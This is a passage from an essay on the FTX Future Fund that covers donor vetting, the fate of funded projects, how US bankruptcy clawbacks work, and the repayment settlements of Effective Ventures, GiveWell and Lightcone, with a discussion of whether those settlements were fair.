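That is a good defence against the charge of missing the theft, but not against the charge of relying on him. A man's reputation for lying to investors is a reason to be careful about promising his money to students and small charities, whether or not he is stealing it.

Some organisations were more careful. MITRE, an American research organisation, turned down $485,000 for work on bioweapons security, and Our World in Data had declined a much larger offer after making checks. Neither told Bloomberg News why, so they may have been shrewd or just cautious about cryptocurrency. Ridge Barker, a lawyer, argued in the same article that nobody could expect charities to find what Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had missed with far greater resources. Effective Ventures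 now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, but its American chief executive thinks these checks would probably not have uncovered FTX's fraud either, and that only a financial audit might have.

The fund could have protected its grantees better without anyone uncovering a fraud. A forum discussion soon after the collapse, *How could we have avoided this*, noted that Bankman-Fried's fortune made up a very large share of all the money behind effective altruism, and that everyone could see this. His fortune rested on cryptocurrency, which had been falling for much of 2022, so even an honest FTX could have gone bankrupt. The simplest precaution would have been to promise only money that the fund already held in its own accounts. The FTX estate might have tried to recover that money too, but Kettnaker would at least have known before he moved to Cambridge whether the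 fund had the money for his grant.

### What became of the projects

Many of the fund's better-known projects outlived it. In AI safety, Ought moved Elicit into a separate company in 2023, and in 2025 that company raised $22 million from investors, more than four times what the Future Fund had put in. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The Center for AI Safety taught its ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022 and later offered other courses on AI safety. The contest on hidden behaviour in neural networks took place in 2022 and again in 2023, when its subject was large language models.

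Outside AI, SecureBio continued its work on early warning of outbreaks. Effective Ventures decided to close and turn its projects into independent organisations. Two of those projects, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, have outlasted the Effective Ventures charities.

This sample is flattering because organisations with names and websites are easier to follow than a student who got $5,000 for a summer of research, and the fund made far more small grants than large ones. A project's survival is also weak evidence that the grant mattered. If anything, it shows that the project could find money elsewhere, which fits the team's own view that other donors would have paid for the best of its staff-led grants.

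The fund may have had more influence on what other people were willing to fund. Tallinn and other donors paid most of the $7–8 million cost of renovating Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. One of the people behind it later guessed that if FTX had never existed, the venue would still have been worth building, but nobody would have taken the risk of funding it.

### Who took up the methods

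The AI Worldview Prize ended with the fund, about six weeks before its deadline. Open Philanthropy ran a successor in 2023, awarding $225,000 to six essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The question about timing used the same year as the Future Fund's, 2043. The Future Fund had, unusually, tied its prizes to set shifts in its own probability estimates, whereas Open Philanthropy paid for the essays its judges found most valuable.

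Regranting lasted better. Manifund opened a regranting programme in 2023, with budgets of about $50,000 to $400,000 per regrantor, and has since concentrated on AI safety. These budgets are generally smaller than the Future Fund's, so each mistake wastes less money, but a programme of that size can't do much for a project that needs millions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rapid grants look similar, though they did not grow out of the Future Fund's work. The fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* dates the selection of the volunteers to 2022, when the Future Fund was running its own trial. The main difference is what happens after a grant. In an example from *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, Alice, a volunteer with a budget of $200,000, recommends $50,000 for an institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays the institute, and Alice has $150,000 left. When the fund's regular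 round later recommends a sum for the same institute, the fund subtracts the $50,000 from that sum. Alice's budget then grows or shrinks depending on how highly her choice is valued in that round.

This gives Alice a reason to care about quality, as the Future Fund had tried to do for its regrantors by basing part of their pay on the quality of their grants. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that if the worst possible score for a grant is zero, Alice loses no more by funding something harmful than by funding something useless, so she might gamble on a dangerous project with a small chance of a huge success. The Future Fund screened grants for harm to catch that kind of project.

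The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds. By comparison, the Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors alone.

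## Who had to give the money back?

Several organisations that had received large sums from FTX had to return some or all of the money, while most people with small grants seem to have kept theirs. The FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under new management) demanded these repayments, known as clawbacks, because it had to recover as much as it could for customers and other creditors.

### How a clawback works

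American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company's estate cancel certain payments the company made in the two years before it filed. For FTX that period began in November 2020, so it covered every grant the Future Fund made. Section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* gives the estate two grounds for canceling a payment.

It can show that the company paid with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" the people it owed. The relevant intent is the company's, so even an honest recipient can lose.

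Alternatively, the estate doesn't have to prove intent if it can show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" while it was in financial trouble. Usually that means the company was already insolvent or the payment made it so. It is also enough that the company had unreasonably little capital left, or was taking on debts it expected to be unable to pay. A gift easily counts as less than equivalent value, since the giver gets nothing back that a creditor could sell.

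The law firm Kirkland & Ellis explains that the estate has to prove insolvency on the balance of probabilities, and intent to defraud by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence". Neither looked very difficult to prove for gifts made in 2022, given that billions of dollars of customers' money was missing and FTX's leaders had been convicted of fraud.

Most grantees could say they had already spent the money on the work FTX wanted, but that didn't fit the defence in section 548. Recipients who acted in good faith can keep a payment to the extent that they gave the company value in return, and the statute defines value as property, or as paying off or securing a debt. A student who spends a $5,000 grant on a summer of research may produce something useful to the world, but not something FTX's creditors can divide. The fund's $10 million investment in HelixNano was different because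 an investor gets a stake in the company, and the estate would have had to argue about what that stake was worth.

Some grantees hoped to argue that Alameda had wanted the research for its own sake and so had received what it paid for. That argument is hard to reconcile with the statute's definition.

Once the estate has cancelled a payment, Section 550, which FindLaw reproduces, allows it to collect from the first recipient, anyone for whose benefit the company made the payment, and anyone who received the money later. The estate can't recover from a later recipient who took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that the payment was open to challenge. Only later recipients have this extra defence. A further clause, quoted in the court opinion *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, also protects anyone who then receives the money from that person in good faith.

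The text of this defence does not require that the bankrupt company received the value. A researcher on a charity's payroll should therefore be safe, because they exchanged work for a salary. Someone who received a no-strings grant from that charity is in a weaker position, because the grant was a gift rather than an exchange.

It therefore mattered which entity had paid a grant, and Beckstead had told universities that the money might come from any of several entities. 1Day Sooner got its $25,000 directly from North Dimension, a bankrupt FTX company, so 1Day Sooner was a first recipient. A grantee paid by the foundation could try to argue that the foundation was the first recipient, though courts often look past an intermediary that only passes money on.

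Congress passed a law to protect charities from clawbacks, the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998. The act is much narrower than the summary in Bankruptcy Practice's *Section 6.35 Immunity for Charitable Gifts* (2007), which describes it as stopping trustees from challenging good-faith charitable contributions as fraudulent transfers. It covers gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or more if the donor usually gave more. The donor must be a "natural person", not a company, and the recipient must be a qualifying charity, which excludes students and independent researchers. Even then, the act only blocks claims based on insolvency and inadequate value, so an estate that can prove intent to defraud can still recover the gift. FTX's corporate gifts were not protected because the donor was a company, and they would probably have been open to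 clawback even if they had met every condition.

### What the estate collected

In March 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX. According to the examiner's report that year, the estate's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX companies. They pursued the largest first, then the next largest, and then worked with a second law firm on smaller ones. They decided the smallest would probably cost more to recover than they were worth. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them.

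These figures cover all of FTX's charitable giving. The Future Fund had made only 262 grants and investments by June 2022, and the examiner's figures don't separate its share of the $70 million from the rest. No later total seems to have appeared.

The payment from Effective Ventures, the legal home of the fund's two biggest recipients, would make up 38% of the $70 million. Effective Ventures settled before the examiner started work. The other non-profits paid less than $900,000 each on average.

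The examiner did not specify the amount below which donations were too small to pursue. Many people with grants of less than $50,000 received letters asking for the money back, so even recipients of small grants faced worry and legal fees.

### Four settlements

Effective Ventures, GiveWell and Lightcone Infrastructure have all published what they paid.

| Recipient | Received from FTX | Paid to the estate | Share | Source of the payment |
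|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | $26.8 million | 100% | FTX money, and other money whose donors agreed |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through an intermediary | $625,000 | 42% | Its own unrestricted funds |
| Lightcone | About $4 million | $1.7 million | About 43% | Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation |

Effective Ventures paid $26,786,503, of which the British charity returned $4,246,503 and the American charity returned the remaining $22.54 million. Britain's charity regulator later reported the British figure, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, asked why it was so far from the total.

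The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue. Section 548 does not cover payments that old, but *Enhancing the Estate* explains that section 544(b) sometimes lets an estate bring a challenge that a creditor could have brought under state law. A commenter under Habryka's post thought, from memory, that four years was an important threshold, and most of this money was older than that. It would also have been harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent in 2018. The same commenter thought Effective Ventures had most likely concluded that it had no viable defence for the 2022 money.

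Most of the American charity's share was meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. By June 2022 the Future Fund had announced about $29 million for those two, more than all of Effective Ventures received from FTX that year. Some of the $29 million may have reached them another way, but the gap fits the other evidence that the fund paid only part of what it promised.

GiveWell mostly recommends global health charities, so its grant probably came from a part of FTX's giving outside the Future Fund. GiveWell received the money through the non-profit New Ventures Fund and passed it on to its top charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that the two organisations each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell's half of the $1.5 million was $750,000, and it repaid $625,000 after deducting $125,000 in costs. If the New Ventures Fund paid the same, the estate recovered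 83% of the grant. In return, GiveWell's top charities no longer had to fear a claim on the money they had received.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports research on threats to humanity's survival, also went through settlement proceedings over returning its FTX money. It shared the outcome on the EA Forum because many readers there might face the same demands.

In 2024 the estate sued Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue, and its legal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). It sought about $5 million transferred between March and October 2022. Habryka replied that Lightcone had received only about $4 million in grants. The other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had put up for a property purchase and that a title company was still holding. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and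 when the title company tried to return the deposit to North Dimension, nobody there answered.

Lightcone had spent or contractually committed almost all the grant money by the time FTX failed. It offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in reserves, and the estate refused without a counter-offer. Lightcone had also ignored some of the estate's messages during 2023. Habryka said that every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, and that he now thought this advice was a mistake.

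Lightcone settled for $1.7 million. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation supplied the money as an advance on future support. Tallinn now expects to pay only half of what the fund's recommenders award Lightcone, until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million. Legal fees of around $600,000, or 15% of the original grants, brought Lightcone's total cost to about $2.3 million. Returning every grant would have cost $4 million. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the case.

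Effective Ventures and Lightcone had both received their money in 2022, and neither had an obvious legal defence that the other lacked. Effective Ventures returned everything and Lightcone less than half, most likely because Effective Ventures could find the money and Lightcone couldn't. Effective Ventures also had a reputation to protect across a set of charities that needed to keep raising money.

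### The November 2024 deadline

A US bankruptcy estate normally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims like these, so FTX's deadline passed in November 2024. The estate could have tried to extend the deadline but apparently did not. Sending a letter demanding money, or negotiating over one, did not pause the two-year period.

Some recipients remained at risk after the deadline. It did not end lawsuits that the estate had already filed, and it did not protect recipients who had signed tolling agreements. These agreements give the estate more time to sue, usually so that both sides can keep negotiating out of court. Other countries' laws may also allow more time. One recipient in New Zealand would not feel certain until that country's six-year limit had passed, but doubted that Sullivan & Cromwell would hire local lawyers over a small grant.

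Everyone else could legally keep their grants, including any unspent money. One independent researcher had received $33,000 in two grants during the summer of 2022 and still had about a fifth of it. The researcher emailed the estate for months, offering to return the remainder, but got no reply. The researcher then planned to give it to Feeding America, a network of food banks, because FTX had shown no interest in American poverty and the gift would not advance the projects for which FTX's leaders had taken the money. Another recipient divided an entire grant between GiveWell's recommended charities and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

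The researcher knew of many others who kept their money and felt fine about it. The researcher also knew someone who had quit a job and moved to another country, believing the FTX money would always be there, and thought that person could fairly count the cost of moving back as money already spent.

The FTX Recovery Trust, the estate's successor, has continued to dispute money for effective altruist causes, though the latest dispute was over a former employee's bonus, not a Future Fund grant. In January 2026, Judge Karen Owens ruled that Ross Rheingans-Yoo, whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's giving, could send $650,000 of his bonus to 1Day Sooner. The trust had objected, but Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026) reports that Owens found no credible basis for the objection.

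### Was it fair?

The case for the charities is that they did nothing wrong. They accepted money from a company that leading investors trusted and spent it on the agreed work. Habryka argued that bankruptcy law is "kind of broken" here, and noted that several judges who had ruled against non-profits in similar cases had called for better protection. He thought Congress could improve matters considerably by extending the 1998 act to gifts from companies and foundations.

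A commenter in the same thread answered that the charities had at least done some work towards their missions, while FTX's victims had got nothing from the gifts. The commenter doubted that any modest reform would have helped Lightcone. A shorter look-back period would not have helped, because all the transfers took place within about seven months. It would also encourage owners who knew their company was failing to give everything to their favourite causes, as most people would rather give to charity than pay their creditors. A cap based on profits would have protected very little, because FTX reported large losses on its taxes. Extending the 1998 act to companies would still leave gifts open to challenge where the donor intended to defraud.

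I find the commenter's case stronger as an argument about the law. A rule that lets charities keep stolen money whenever they spend it quickly would reward speed, which was already one of people's concerns about the Future Fund.

It is less convincing as an argument about who should bear the loss in a particular case. When a charity repays a grant it has already spent, it has to use other money. GiveWell paid from funds it could have used for other programmes, and Lightcone is paying through smaller grants in future. Later beneficiaries and donors who had no dealings with FTX therefore bear the loss.

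There is also a good reason to treat individuals more gently than organisations. A researcher who spent six months on a funded project gave up six months of other paid work, and repaying the grant would leave that person worse off than if they had never received it. A cancer charity that spends a $500,000 grant on cancer research has furthered its mission, and although repaying the money is painful, the charity ends up roughly where it would have been without the gift. This argument is stronger for a charity with reserves than for one that hired staff or signed a lease because of the grant.

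The estate's lawyers took a much harsher view of the giving. In July 2023 they sued Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Wang and Singh, alleging that the FTX Foundation had "served little purpose other than to enhance the public stature of Defendants". They called its projects "frequently misguided and sometimes dystopian" (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island*). Their examples included $30,000 for a book on how to work out people's "utility functions" (roughly, what they want and how much) and $400,000 for animated YouTube videos about effective altruism.

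The most lurid example was a memo about buying the Pacific nation of Nauru and building a bunker there, so that the majority of effective altruists would survive a disaster that killed at least half of humanity. The survivors would also build a laboratory for human genetic enhancement. The lawyers described the memo as an exchange between a foundation officer and Gabriel Bankman-Fried, Sam's brother. Gabriel's lawyer replied that his client had only received a link to the memo by email, and had not written, requested or forwarded it.

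These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit, and the lawyers had reason to choose the strangest items they could find. A book and some videos are weak evidence about a fund that put $30 million into biorisk. The quality of the projects hardly mattered legally, because an excellent vaccine charity would have had as much trouble as someone planning a bunker in showing that FTX received property in return.

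### Does it matter that customers got their money back?

FTX (2026) announced a fifth payout to creditors, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. Unchained calculated in *FTX to Send Roughly $900 Million to Creditors in Fifth Distribution* that this would bring total repayments to 105% of approved claims for customers, 103% for general creditors and lenders, and 120% for people with the smallest claims.

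Most creditors have recovered slightly more than the dollar value of their claims, but the estate set that value at the time of the bankruptcy, when cryptocurrency prices were very low. Bitcoin had risen about sixfold by 2025, so a customer who received 105% of the 2022 value of their bitcoin would have got back less than a fifth of what the coins were worth by then. Even for a customer who held only dollars, an extra 5% after almost four years does not keep up with inflation.

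The $70 million from charities made little difference to any of this. It is less than a tenth of the July 2026 payout alone.

Because repayments to creditors were high, some grantees argued that a charity that returned its grant might be able to claim the money back as a creditor, which would make returning it pointless. Others replied that an insolvent company should have been paying its debts instead of making donations, and that a charity had no claim to a gift the company could never afford. One grantee understood from the bankruptcy plan that money returned late would go towards government fines rather than to customers.

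The repayments weaken the case for asking a small charity to return money it spent years ago, since doing so would now barely help any defrauded customer. But they do little to show that the grants were harmless. In 2022 nobody had asked the customers whether they wanted to fund alignment research or vaccine trials, and they spent years without their savings, not knowing how much they would get back. Anyone who still holds unspent FTX money has a weaker excuse for keeping it than the charities did, because giving it up would not take money from another project.
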